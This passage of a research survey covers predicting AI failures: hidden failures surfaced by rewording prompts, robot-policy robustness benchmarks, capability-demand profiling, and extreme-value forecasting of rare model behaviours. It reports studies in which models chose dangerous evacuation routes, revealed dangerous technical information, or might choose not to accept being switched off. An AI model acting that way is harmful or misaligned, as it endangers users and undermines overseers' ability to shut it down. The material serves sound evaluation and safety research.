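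Among the tenth of clean prompts that the program ranked as riskiest, 41% failed at least once in the long test, compared with 16% of all clean prompts. Retesting only that tenth would have found 25.4% of the hidden failures, against 10% for a random tenth. For the other model, Gemma 3n E4B, retesting the riskiest tenth would have found 18.7%. A much simpler rule, ranking prompts by their similarity to ones that had already failed, did nearly as well for Qwen. This suggests that the hidden failures, though each looks random on its own, are partly systematic and cluster around certain kinds of request.

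The ranking helps testers spend a limited budget, but a low rank does not show that a prompt is safe, because about three-quarters of Qwen's hidden failures were outside the top tenth. The automated judge's labels matched a human's on only 80% of a 200-answer sample. The study also trained and tested the program on prompts from the same benchmark, so it does not show how well the program would work on unfamiliar kinds of requests.

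### Robot tasks with something changed

LIBERO is a widely used benchmark in which a simulated robot arm does 40 household tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate. Many recent policies succeed more than 95% of the time. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on 10,030 variants of these tasks, which they made by changing the camera position, the arm's starting pose, the lighting, the background, the object layout, the wording of the instruction or the image quality. Developers of newer policies now report results on the same variants, as in *ΔWAM* (2026) and *RoboSeed* (2026), the latter from the makers of ABot-M0.

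| Policy | Standard tasks | Camera moved | Arm starts in a different pose | Lighting changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 85.8% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 79.6% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 50.3% | 59.1% |
| ABot-M0 (2026) | 96.8% | 65.7% | 60.8% | 94.9% |
| ΔWAM (2026) | 98.2% | 60.9% | 96.2% | 86.8% |

The standard scores are within four points of each other, but the scores with a moved camera range from 4% to 66%. π0 and UniVLA are one point apart on the standard tasks, but π0 does better with a moved camera and UniVLA does far better with a new starting pose. The newer policies have improved a great deal, though unevenly. A forecast based on the 2025 models that a new starting pose would be among the worst changes would have been right about ABot-M0 but wrong about ΔWAM, which lost only two points to it. ΔWAM's lowest score was 58.4%, on rearranged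 objects. The policy in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lost 1.6 points when the lighting changed and 78.8 when the camera moved.

High scores on a variant can also mislead. Several models in Fei and colleagues' tests did surprisingly well with reworded instructions, largely because they were ignoring the instructions. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded about as often on one group of tasks when the researchers removed the instruction. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the arm still tended to go for the original object.

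In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), moving objects had a similarly severe effect. Success rates that had been above 90% nearly collapsed. On one group of tasks, π0.5 still succeeded 38% of the time, but OpenVLA and π0 never did.

The closest match in headline scores comes from *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), in which GR00T-N1.7 and AVA-VLA both succeeded in exactly 95% of standard runs. Averaged over 22 kinds of disturbance, the success rate was 57.4% for GR00T-N1.7 and 49.7% for AVA-VLA. Part of the gap arose when the researchers added one distracting clause to the instruction. AVA-VLA and OpenVLA-OFT then failed nearly every time, while the other five policies kept at least 60% of their normal success rates.

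The OpenVLA-OFT result is odd because that policy did well on some tasks with no instruction at all. Chen and colleagues tested each model together with the software that connects it to the simulator, which may explain part of the difference. If it doesn't, the policy can do some tasks with no instruction but fails when the instruction is too long, and few people would think to test for that combination.

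*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tests 17 policies and also examines combinations of changes. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 69.6% of runs under one change and 94.2% under another. If each change caused only the failures it causes alone, the success rate under both would be at least 63.8%. It was 12.5%, and the other four policies tested on this pair did about as badly. Testing one change at a time therefore poorly predicts the effect of two together. A real workplace can easily differ from the training data in three ways at once, and the 42 kinds of change in this benchmark make 861 possible pairs and 11,480 possible sets of three.

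### Choosing the way out of a fire

A general-purpose model that plans a robot's route can make a dangerous choice before the robot moves. In *Before We Trust Them*, Han, Seo and colleagues (2026) gave five language models from 2024 and 2025 a description of a burning building and four directions to choose from. Each model answered 100 times and always chose the exit. The researchers then mentioned that the user's thesis materials were in the lab.

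GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash still chose the exit every time, and GPT-4o did so 98 times. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it only 67 times. In 32 runs it sent the user to a professor's office for the documents, and in one it chose a server room that the description didn't mention. Llama-3-8b chose the exit 46 times. All five models would have scored perfectly on a test without the thesis, and a buyer might reasonably have picked Gemini 2.5 Flash over 2.0 because it was newer.

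The same models also drew routes on grid maps made of text symbols. Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded on 66% of attempts at the easy map and 93% at the medium one, so again, doing well on a harder test did not imply doing well on an easier one. GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at the three fully visible maps. On a map where the only route to the goal crossed unknown squares, it succeeded on 93% of attempts, and some of its failed routes broke an explicit rule against diagonal moves.

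The evacuation result is an elicitation probability for one prompt. Its 95% confidence interval, 57% to 76%, covers only random variation in answers to that prompt, so it can't be applied to other fires. Faghih and colleagues' results suggest that rewording the description might change the figure more than repeating the test would. The experiment shows that a small detail can change a model's choice from safe to dangerous, but not how often such details come up in real emergencies.

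### Whether the changes resemble real ones

In all these tests, the researchers chose which conditions to vary, and a real setting may vary in other ways. *Dismantling the Illusion of Vision-Language-Action Models Competence via Explicit Distributional Shifts* criticises benchmark designers for choosing changes by intuition and notes that no simulation can include everything that happens in reality. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-X*, also argue that existing tests do not adequately capture complex shifts.

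*LIBERO-Pro2.0* allows a rough check of whether coping with one set of changes carries over to another, because it tests two versions of OpenVLA-OFT. Its developers trained one on the original LIBERO tasks, and Fei and colleagues trained the other on data that included their own variants. The two versions scored 59.3% and 59.2% with changes made before the run, and 64.3% and 63.8% with changes made during it. Training on the variants brought no visible benefit on a different group's changes.

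In the same study, training π0.5 on the kinds of change that would appear in the test, with ten demonstrations of each of eight tasks, raised its average success on new tasks from 47.9% to 70.1%. Just over two-thirds of the improvement came from obstacles in the arm's path, where success rose from 19.8% to 96.3%. With an altered camera, it rose only from 8.1% to 20.8%. Developers can sometimes fix a weakness once a test has revealed it, but the higher score then shows how well the policy handles changes it has practised and gives little information about changes nobody has thought of.

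The timing of a change also affects how often a policy succeeds. A robot policy called LingBot-VA succeeded 6.3% of the time when the camera changed before the run and 60.8% when it changed partway through. The pattern reversed for changes to where the arm had to put an object, with 56.7% success when the location moved before the run and 29.2% when it moved during the run. A description such as "camera moved" is therefore too vague to support a forecast, because it leaves out when the change happened.

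Overall scores on these benchmarks also depend on weights that don't come from a real site. Chen and colleagues give each of their 22 disturbances equal weight, and ten of them affect the camera image. They acknowledge that a site with frequent communication delays would need a different weighting. In Fei and colleagues' benchmark, the weight of each kind of change depends on how many variants of it the designers made. *DIVA* (2026) lists 1,601 variants with image noise and 1,076 with altered backgrounds. Overall scores also depend on how severe the changes are. In *SimpleMemVLA* (2026), success on these variants falls from 90.5% at the easiest of five difficulty levels to 56.3% at the hardest, so a milder or harsher selection would produce a very different overall score.

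Each variant in that test gets only one run, so a failure on a particular variant might be systematic or due to chance. The LIBERO tests also all take place in simulation, and Chen and colleagues list trials on real robots among future work.

In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) drew on 26 language-model benchmarks to catalogue 57 ways that benchmarks can mislead the people who rely on them. The catalogue, called BenchRisk, also lists 196 remedies. It scores the risk of each fault as severity times likelihood. For example, developers who can run a benchmark as often as they like can tune a model to it. This fault has a severity of 0.8 and a starting likelihood of 1, so its risk is 0.8. Restricting access cuts the likelihood by 70%, which lowers the risk to 0.24. All 26 benchmarks had significant risks in at least one area.

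These numbers are expert judgements. When five of the researchers separately scored the same benchmark, they all agreed on 117 of the 196 remedies. BenchRisk is a useful checklist for anyone about to base a decision on a benchmark, but its scores don't measure how often such decisions turn out wrong.

### What averages are good for

Average scores still separate strong systems from weak ones well. Faghih and colleagues ranked the models by accuracy and by reliable share, then compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau. Tau is the number of pairs of models that the two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It was between 0.83 and 0.93 on each benchmark, so the more accurate model was also the more reliable one in over 90% of pairs.

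Robot policies show a similar pattern. Across pairs of the 17 policies in *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, the policy with the higher standard score also did better about 80% of the time when changes came before the run, and about 90% of the time when they came during it. The standard scores alone would have predicted the ranking under these changes fairly well.

A guess based on the average score is much less useful for choosing among the leaders. Five of the 17 policies scored between 97.1% and 98.5% on the standard tasks, but between 64.6% and 81.8% on tasks with changes during the run. Faghih and colleagues found 164 pairs of language models with accuracies within three points of each other, and in 40 of those pairs the more accurate model had the smaller reliable share. Buyers usually choose among systems with similar scores, where the average helps least.

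The standard score also does not directly estimate the failure rate under changed conditions. LingBot-VA, the best of the 17 on standard tasks, failed in 1.5% of standard runs and 18.2% of runs with changes partway through.

The amount of extra testing required is a stronger reason to rely on average scores for robots than for language models. Testing two wordings of half the questions takes as many prompts as one ordinary benchmark run, and Faghih and colleagues found that it measured average accessibility about as precisely as an ordinary run measures accuracy, except on their smallest benchmark. For a robot policy, Chen and colleagues needed 13,200 disturbed runs in addition to 200 standard ones. That is practical in simulation, but it would take more than nine days of continuous work on a physical arm that needs a minute per attempt. A company with several candidate policies could use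 the standard scores to drop the weakest and save the longer tests for the rest.

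## Predicting failure from a model's capabilities and a task's demands

Nobody can test a model under every combination of changes that a workplace might bring. Some researchers therefore measure a model's capabilities and a task's demands separately, then compare the two to predict whether the model will succeed. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) explains the idea with a high jumper. If an athlete can clear at most two metres, anyone can predict that they will fail at three. Knowing that the athlete has cleared 85% of past jumps is much less helpful, because that figure depends on how high the bar was.

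A benchmark score depends on the mix of easy and hard questions as well as on the model. To replace such scores, researchers need a measure of difficulty that works for very different tasks.

An assessor is a model that predicts whether another model will succeed on a given case, usually without running that other model. Earlier assessors relied on features that people could not easily interpret, and they often did badly on unfamiliar kinds of task. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) presents ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), a method meant to fix both problems.

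### How ADeLe measures demands and abilities

ADeLe starts with 18 rubrics for scoring a task's demands. Eleven cover general capabilities, such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover features that make a question harder without requiring more skill, namely how unusual it is and how much work it involves. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5+. A nineteenth score, from 0 to 100, measures how hard the answer is to guess, since a model can get a multiple-choice question right by luck.

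A question can score high on one demand scale and zero on another. In a well-known psychology test, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally isn't looking, and the question is where Sally will look for it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this question might be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

To make the scales comparable, the team used a rule of thumb that about one person in 10^(l − 1) can solve a problem at level l. By this rule, about one person in 100 can solve a level 3 problem, and about one in 10,000 can solve a level 5 problem. The team left proper calibration of the levels to future work.

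OpenAI's GPT-4o then applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Five of the researchers scored a sample of 900 by hand. Agreement between their consensus scores and GPT-4o's averaged 0.86 on an index where anything above 0.7 counts as good. The scores also showed that a benchmark can demand abilities its name doesn't suggest. One benchmark of medical calculations, for example, depended heavily on finding the relevant details in a long text.

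Next, the team ran 15 language models on the questions. For each model and each scale, they plotted the success rate at every demand level and fitted an S-shaped curve. The model's ability on that scale is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. They counted a question at a given level only if none of its other demands was higher, to keep other difficulties from distorting the curve.

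Llama-3.1-405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science and correctly answered 62% of the questions used for that curve. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would lower its accuracy to below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3, as a high jumper who attempts more high bars fails more often without becoming a worse jumper.

The 18 abilities form the model's ability profile, which a developer can compare with the demands of a new task. DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B has abilities between 4.2 and 4.5 in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning. A typical question from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, demands only levels 2, 1 and 0 of these abilities, respectively, and the model answers 90.5% of the questions correctly. On the hard version of OlymMATH, where some demands are around 4 or 5, it answers only 13.3% correctly. Both benchmarks are supposed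 to test mathematical reasoning, so a buyer who had seen only one of these scores would have badly misjudged the other.

### From profiles to a forecast

In the preprint of their paper, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) give an example with four abilities. A system has abilities of (1, 2, 4, 2), and a task has demands of (0, 4, 1, 0). Subtracting the demands from the abilities gives (1, −2, 3, 2), so the system falls short only on the second ability. They predict that it will fail because of this shortfall. Comparing averages would have suggested success, because the abilities average 2.25 and the demands only 1.25.

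This forecast assumes that strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in another. Prunty and colleagues point out that this is true of some tasks but not others. Careful planning can compensate for a poor memory, but good spatial reasoning won't help someone who has never learned to work a car's controls.

The assumption has a large effect on the forecast. In the supplement to their paper, Zhou and colleagues test a formula that turns each gap between ability and demand into a chance of success, 1/(1 + e^(−gap)), and then averages the chances. In the example, the four chances are 73%, 12%, 95% and 88%. Prunty and colleagues' rule counts only the abilities that the task needs and gives the most weight to the weakest. The two rules give very different forecasts for the same gaps, leaving out any adjustment for guessing or overall difficulty.

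| How the abilities combine | Forecast chance of success |
|---|---|
| The weakest ability decides | 12% |
| Prunty and colleagues' rule | 21% |
| Geometric mean of the four chances | 52% |
| Ordinary average of the four chances | 67% |

With all 18 abilities, one shortfall would lower an average even less. If the other 17 chances were 95% each, the geometric mean would be 85%. Averaging is therefore risky when one missing ability is enough to cause an accident.

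ADeLe's main assessor is a random forest, a program that combines many decision trees. It learns from a model's past results how the 19 numbers relate to success, so no one has to choose a rule. This works only if those results include enough cases with similar combinations of demands.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The team trained a separate assessor for each of the 15 language models and compared it with two alternatives that used the text of the question. One was a random forest given a numerical summary of the question's words. The other was Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model fine-tuned to predict success.

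They measured each assessor's AUROC and calibration error. The AUROC, the same measure as the AUC for the chest X-rays, shows how well an assessor ranks successes above failures, and guessing scores 0.5. The calibration error is the average gap between the success rate an assessor predicts and the actual rate. Forecast A in the warehouse example had good ranking but poor calibration.

The team tested the assessors on unseen questions from familiar tasks, then on whole tasks, and finally whole benchmarks, that were left out of the training data. In the table, the first number is the AUROC and the second is the calibration error in percentage points. The averages give more weight to more accurate language models.

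| Assessor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand levels | 0.839 / 1.1 | 0.810 / 2.2 | 0.747 / 3.7 |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 0.840 / 4.3 | 0.788 / 7.5 | 0.692 / 12.1 |
| Summary of the words | 0.805 / 3.2 | 0.740 / 4.7 | 0.480 / 11.4 |

On familiar tasks, the fine-tuned model ranked questions as well as the predictor based on demand levels, but training it took about 300 hours on a graphics processor, while the demand-level predictor took four seconds on a laptop chip. On new benchmarks, the demand-level predictor did better, particularly in calibration. The predictor based on a summary of the words did slightly worse than guessing on the new benchmarks, presumably because it had learned which topics a model was good at in the old ones.

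Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a web page about the research, reports that the method predicts performance on new tasks with "~88% accuracy" for models such as GPT-4o. The closest figure in the paper is GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.882, but that is for familiar tasks, and AUROC is not the share of forecasts that were right. GPT-4o's AUROC was 0.852 on new tasks and 0.826 on new benchmarks.

Forecasts for the strongest models lost more accuracy. For OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the 15, the AUROC fell from 0.853 on familiar tasks to 0.710 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues blame a shortage of questions hard enough to challenge such models, and gaps in the combinations of demands the questions cover. They expect wider coverage to make forecasts as accurate for new benchmarks as for familiar ones, which is plausible but untested. The newest of the 15 models date from around the start of 2025, and current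 models would find even fewer of the questions difficult.

Some of the accuracy also comes from features of tests that may not exist in a workplace. A robot's task, for example, has no multiple-choice options. An assessor that used only three features of each question (how unusual, how large and how guessable it was) had an AUROC of 0.742 on familiar tasks and 0.644 on new benchmarks. But an assessor without those three features still reached 0.731 on new benchmarks, so the forecasts do not depend on them much.

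A harder problem to fix is that two wordings of the same question would normally get the same demand levels, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. The assessor then makes the same forecast for both, even if the model answers only one correctly. Faghih and colleagues found many such questions in the tests described in the previous section.

### How well people predict failures

An assessor can be useful without being very accurate, because the usual alternative is human judgement. Zhou and colleagues summarise several experiments testing that judgement. In one, Nicholas Carlini asked people to predict how GPT-4 would perform, and they did only slightly better than chance. Vafa and colleagues (2024) found that people who had already used a language model tended to overestimate how well it would do in future, particularly if the model was large and the stakes were high.

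Experience with weaker models may also make people overconfident in their judgement. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024), Lexin Zhou and colleagues found that people's predictions became less reliable as AI systems became more capable. A safety engineer who learned to anticipate one model's mistakes may therefore be worse at anticipating its successor's.

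Asking the model to explain itself does not solve this. Steyvers and colleagues found that people could not reliably tell from a language model's explanation whether a statement was correct. Longer explanations made people more confident, whether or not the statement was correct.

Vafa and colleagues argue that the best model is the one whose successes people can predict most reliably. Prunty and colleagues similarly would rather deploy a weaker system with predictable failures than a more accurate one with unpredictable failures. This makes sense for a robot, because its owner can keep it off wet floors if it always fails there, whereas a robot that fails slightly less often but at unpredictable moments needs constant supervision.

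Carlini's participants and ADeLe's assessors faced different questions, so their results don't show how much better an assessor is than a person. Zhou and colleagues suggest that ability profiles may help people make better predictions. A direct test would give two groups of people the same cases and show the profiles to only one group.

### Matching AI systems to jobs

Prunty and colleagues tried to apply the approach to real work. They asked employees only about their jobs, because they think employees can describe their own work well but would struggle to judge an unfamiliar AI system.

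To profile the AI systems, the team collected 19,535 benchmark questions and had two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, rate each question's demands on 18 capabilities. This set differs from ADeLe's and includes memory, planning and understanding of objects. The team dropped two capabilities because the raters could not agree on them. One was attention and resisting distraction, and the other was remembering to do something later. Both matter for machines near people, and two of the robot policies in *LIBERO-MOR* failed when given one distracting clause.

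The team merged the remaining 16 capabilities into eight, because questions that demanded one often demanded others too. They then profiled three systems from Google and three from OpenAI, and all six had similar strengths and weaknesses. Average ability was highest for factual knowledge, at 5.6 on a scale where one unit corresponds to one level of demand. It was lowest, at 0.3, for object permanence (keeping track of things that are out of sight). The systems were also weak at planning and at reasoning about how to use objects, both of which a driver or a warehouse robot needs along with object permanence.

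To measure what tasks demand, 410 employees in six kinds of work each chose the five activities that mattered most in their jobs. For each activity, they picked the five most important capabilities and divided 100 points among them. A system's suitability for an activity is the average of its capability scores, weighted by those points. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest suitability score for all 18 activities.

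The employees' points measure how important a capability is to a task. Nobody measured how much of that capability the task requires, so the score can't show whether a system has enough of it. Prunty and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the scores as comparative and unsuitable for predicting success.

Suppose the score for a job is weighted 95% on factual knowledge and 5% on object permanence. A system with the average abilities above would score 0.95 × 5.6 + 0.05 × 0.3, or about 5.3, close to the highest score it could get. The system could still be dangerous if, on every shift, it had to remember that a person who had walked behind a shelf was still there.

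Employees are also likely to undervalue abilities such as object permanence and spatial reasoning. They rarely selected either, and Prunty and colleagues think this may be because people use them without noticing. Employers don't need to ask about these abilities because almost every human applicant has them, but an AI system may lack them.

The team recommends rating each task's demands directly, which would solve the first problem. They did not do so because employees would have had to rate individual cases across all their activities, and few workplaces have datasets of tasks that a language model could rate instead. Their method recovered the profiles of 20 simulated systems with known abilities well, but the simulation used the same assumptions as the method. Nobody has yet compared the suitability scores with how the six systems performed in those jobs. The team presents the scores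 as a way to choose what to pilot, which is reasonable for office work, but a pilot is itself risky when mistakes can injure people.

### Driving scenes and physical tasks

Driving may suit demand scales better than office work does, because cameras record every case and much of what makes a scene difficult can be measured. *Predictability in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Martí-Pérez, 2025), a thesis plan funded by the carmaker Renault, proposes scales for how much of an object is hidden, lighting contrast, weather severity and scene complexity. The scales would show, for example, whether a system misses signs because of heavy rain or low contrast. They are also meant to predict performance on combinations of conditions that testers have never tried.

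The plan starts with a simpler assessor for traffic signs. It would predict how closely the box that a detector draws around a sign will overlap with the sign's true position, using information such as the car's location and speed, the weather, and the image's blur and brightness. Martí-Pérez wants it to warn before the detector processes the image. But one proposed input is the detector's confidence, which is available only after the detector has run, so an assessor that used it would be closer to a run-time monitor than to a forecast.

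The 2025 paper sets out the plan but reports no results. A good test would fit the scales to scenes with one difficulty at a time, such as rain or a partly hidden sign, and then predict performance on scenes with both. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, two changes together hurt robots' performance far more than their separate effects implied, which suggests that such predictions will be hard.

There is some evidence that difficulty ratings also help predict failure in systems that act on images. *A.D.A.M.O. (Agent for language-Driven Actions with Multimodal Observations)* (2026) tested models that control virtual humans in tasks such as picking up the smallest object. Across all the models, tasks with higher complexity ratings had lower completion rates, with a rank correlation of −0.53. The models nearly always completed the tasks rated simplest. A notable exception was picking up a blue circular object,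 because the models had trouble telling objects apart by colour and shape.

That exception shows the main problem with rating physical tasks from a description. "Pick up the blue circular object" demands little reasoning, but the instruction doesn't show how hard the object is to see. A description may also leave out how slippery an object is, or how quickly a robot must react if the object starts to fall. When researchers moved the camera in *LIBERO-Plus*, several policies did far worse although the instructions stayed the same. A language model that rated only the instructions would have assigned the same demands to both versions.

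Showing the rater an image would help with some of this, but ADeLe's levels also depend on how many people could do a task. Raising the table by a few centimetres made the robot arm in the first section fail most of the time, but nearly everyone could still pick up an apple from it, so the change would not increase the task's demand level. Prunty and colleagues recognise that a human account of a task may misdescribe what a machine needs, and they say the only remedy is to check forecasts against what happens in use.

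Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their rubrics leave out robotics and systems that use images, and do not fully cover navigation. They studied only language models, and they invite others to add scales. Prunty and colleagues attribute similar gaps to the available benchmarks, which are mostly text, and say their framework can take in richer tests as these appear. They add that real products may compensate for a model's weaknesses, for example with a separate program that keeps track of hidden objects.

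These replies are reasonable for sensing problems, since engineers already know that blur and darkness cause trouble and could write scales for them. They are less convincing for conditions that nobody suspects, such as the table height, because engineers wouldn't think to write scales for those.

### Common failures and rare ones

The models in ADeLe's tests also failed far more often than any safety regulator would accept. Even o1 failed on about 16% of the questions. The average calibration error of 1.1 percentage points is small compared with that, but it is about 100 times the failure rate of a machine that fails once in 10,000 cases. The error might be smaller for a more reliable machine, but these experiments cannot show whether it would be.

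Good ranking also helps less when failures are rare. Suppose a robot handles a million cases and fails in 100 of them, and an assessor flags the riskiest tenth for a person to check. If the assessor's scores for successes and failures follow bell curves of the same width, an assessor with an AUROC of 0.84 would catch about 55 of the 100 failures. One with an AUROC of 0.75, roughly the figure for new benchmarks, would catch about 37. In both cases, the person would have to check 100,000 cases, more than 99.9% of which would have gone well anyway.

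The assessor also cannot distinguish cases with the same demand levels. Suppose the driving model from earlier gets half of the scenes with stopped school buses wrong, and these make up 1% of the scenes with a certain set of levels. The best single forecast for the whole group is a failure rate of about 0.5%, which would be calibrated for the group but about 100 times too low for the school bus scenes. To separate them, the assessor would need a scale on which they differ from the other scenes.

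Another difficulty is that a model's ability is defined as the demand level at which it fails half the time. Under the simple formula in the supplement, a model has a 99.99% chance of success on a single ability only when the demand is about nine levels below its ability. The current scales have only five levels above zero, so even a model with an ability of 8 could not reach 99.99% on a task with any demand at all. Real curves have different slopes, but fitting them precisely enough to detect a one-in-10,000 failure rate would take many thousands of questions at each level.

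Zhou and colleagues argue that their results understate what the method can do, because mistakes in grading answers and rating demands add noise that better language models would reduce. They also propose uses that don't require a precise failure rate, such as a company handing a case to a person when its demands exceed what the model can reliably manage. In an earlier experiment that they cite, a small assessor rejected nearly half of the cases that a larger language model would have failed. That saves effort in office work, but the failures it missed would be a serious problem in driving.

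Their other suggestion is more promising for rare failures. Testers could use a model's profile to write cases that strain its weakest abilities, or run the assessor in reverse to find combinations of demands that are likely to cause failure. They would then measure the failure rate with real tests. This should work best for failures caused by a lack of ability.

Some dangerous failures come from a model's priorities rather than a lack of capability. Gemini 2.5 Flash had already shown that it could find the exit, but its priorities changed and it sent a person in a burning building to collect documents. Zhou and colleagues propose adding scales for propensities, meaning what a system tends to do as opposed to what it can do. One of the paper's co-authors calls this a particularly exciting extension for AI safety in the forum post *recent progress on the science of evaluations*.

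## Extrapolating from small samples and past use

Ability profiles work best for failures common enough to show up in a test. A model in wide use may answer billions of requests, and its worst mistake can easily come from a request rarer than any its developers tried. Two methods from AI companies try to forecast behaviour at that scale without rating abilities or demands. One, from a team based mostly at Anthropic, extrapolates from the riskiest cases in a small test. The other, from OpenAI, replays records of past use with a new model.

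### How close each query comes to failure

An ordinary safety test records only whether the model misbehaved. If it never did, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate, but the test doesn't show which queries were most likely to cause a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Two queries that each drew a safe answer might have elicitation probabilities of one in a million and one in fifty.

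When the behaviour is a specific piece of text, researchers can calculate the probability that a model produces it from a single run, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. Otherwise, they have to sample many answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling, which draws the answers from an altered copy of the model that misbehaves more often. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute-force sampling, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000.

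Jones and colleagues use elicitation probabilities to forecast three quantities. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n queries. The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, such as 50%. The aggregate risk is the chance that at least one of n answers shows the behaviour, or 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where pᵢ is the elicitation probability of query i. The aggregate risk can be high even if no single query is likely to produce the behaviour. For example, if each of a thousand queries has a 0.1% chance of producing it, there is a 63% chance that at least one will.

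### Extending a line through the ten highest scores

Raw probabilities are awkward to extrapolate because most of them bunch up near zero and none can exceed one. Jones and colleagues therefore convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p and has no upper limit. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs, shows that for a large family of distributions, log S is close to a straight line at the top end:

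log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b.

The team fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. The score that one query in n exceeds is then Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a, and converting this score back to a probability gives the forecast, exp(−e^(−Q)).

Suppose a museum has a chatbot that occasionally answers in rhyme. Its developer measures the chance of a rhyme for each of 1,000 visitors' questions. The highest chance is 1%, the tenth-highest is 0.01%, and the eight in between fall on a line. Using natural logarithms, the highest chance has a score of −1.53 and the tenth-highest has a score of −2.22. About one question in 1,000 reaches the higher score and one in 100 reaches the lower, which gives a = −3.32 and b = −11.98.

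| Number of questions | Score of the worst question | Chance that it draws a rhyme |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (measured) | −1.53 | 1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −0.83 | 10% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −0.14 | 32% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 0.55 | 56% |

Each tenfold increase in questions halves −log p. This factor of 2 comes from only ten questions, so a slightly different sample could change the forecast a lot. If the worst question in the test still had a 1% chance, the forecast for 100,000 questions would be 13% with a factor of 1.5 and 60% with a factor of 3.

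### How accurate the line was

The main experiments tested whether four of Anthropic's models would reveal dangerous technical information. For each of 19 topics, another model wrote 100,000 queries. Jones and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 of them to forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time.

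The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts must have been very wrong. If that average covers the same forecasts as the factor-of-ten figure, those off by more than a factor of ten missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even these errors were small in absolute terms.

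The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases. A simpler baseline, which assumes that the scores follow a bell curve (so that −log p is log-normal), underestimated it in 72%. The baseline fits its curve to all the scores, most of which come from harmless queries that carry little information about the worst ones. Increasing the test from 100 queries to 1,000 cut the method's average error by 0.68 orders of magnitude and the baseline's by only 0.08.

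Jones and colleagues also forecast choices, which depend on a model's priorities as well as its abilities. They wrote roughly 100,000 sets of instructions, such as telling the model to act as a health assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions, such as whether to accept being switched off. The line's forecast of the highest chance of a bad choice was off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the bell curve. On questions where no instructions in the small test had pushed that chance above 50%, the errors were 14 and 18 points. The line's advantage was therefore modest in the cases where a developer most needs a forecast.

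In all these experiments, the small and large tests drew their queries from the same source. The team studied what happens when the number of queries grows up to a thousandfold and left changes in the kind of query to later work.

### A kind of query that the test missed

Real users' queries vary more than queries that one model writes to order. WildChat is a public collection of about a million conversations between ChatGPT and people who agreed to share them. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used WildChat prompts marked as toxic to forecast the highest chance that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, they extrapolated from 250 prompts to 2,050 others, only about eight times as many, and the forecast was 1.8 orders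 of magnitude too low.

Schwarzer and Niekum distinguish the causes of such errors. Chance variation in the ten highest scores tends to make the forecast slightly too high. A tail that is curved rather than straight can make it too high or too low. A rare kind of query that is missing from the test makes it too low, sometimes far too low.

The museum chatbot could easily have this last problem. Suppose one visitor in 20,000 asks for a birthday poem, and the chatbot nearly always rhymes in reply. A test of 1,000 questions has a 95% chance of containing no such request. In that case, the ten highest scores would look the same as before, and the developer would still forecast a 32% chance of a rhyme on the worst of 100,000 questions. But about five of those questions would be requests for a poem, so the true chance would be close to 100%.

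In the same study, Schwarzer and Niekum apply the method to a simulated agent that crosses a grid to reach a goal. They believe this is the method's first use outside language models. About 0.15% of the grid layouts contain many traps, so a test of 96 layouts has an 87% chance of including none of these, while 1,920 layouts in use would include about three. The risk score here is the agent's regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best possible result.

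Their remedy is to change the agent instead of the forecasting method. They trained it on many simulated pairs of small tests and large deployments to reduce the forecast's error. On new sets of layouts, the squared error fell 14-fold, and the agent also did better on its worst layouts. Ordinary training for better results reduced the error about as much, 15-fold. In a language-model task about keeping a password secret, the new training cut the squared error about 60-fold, while ordinary safety training cut it less than sixfold. However, developers can only do this for kinds of input they can sample during training, and the new tests were of the same kinds as the training ones.

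### Replaying past conversations

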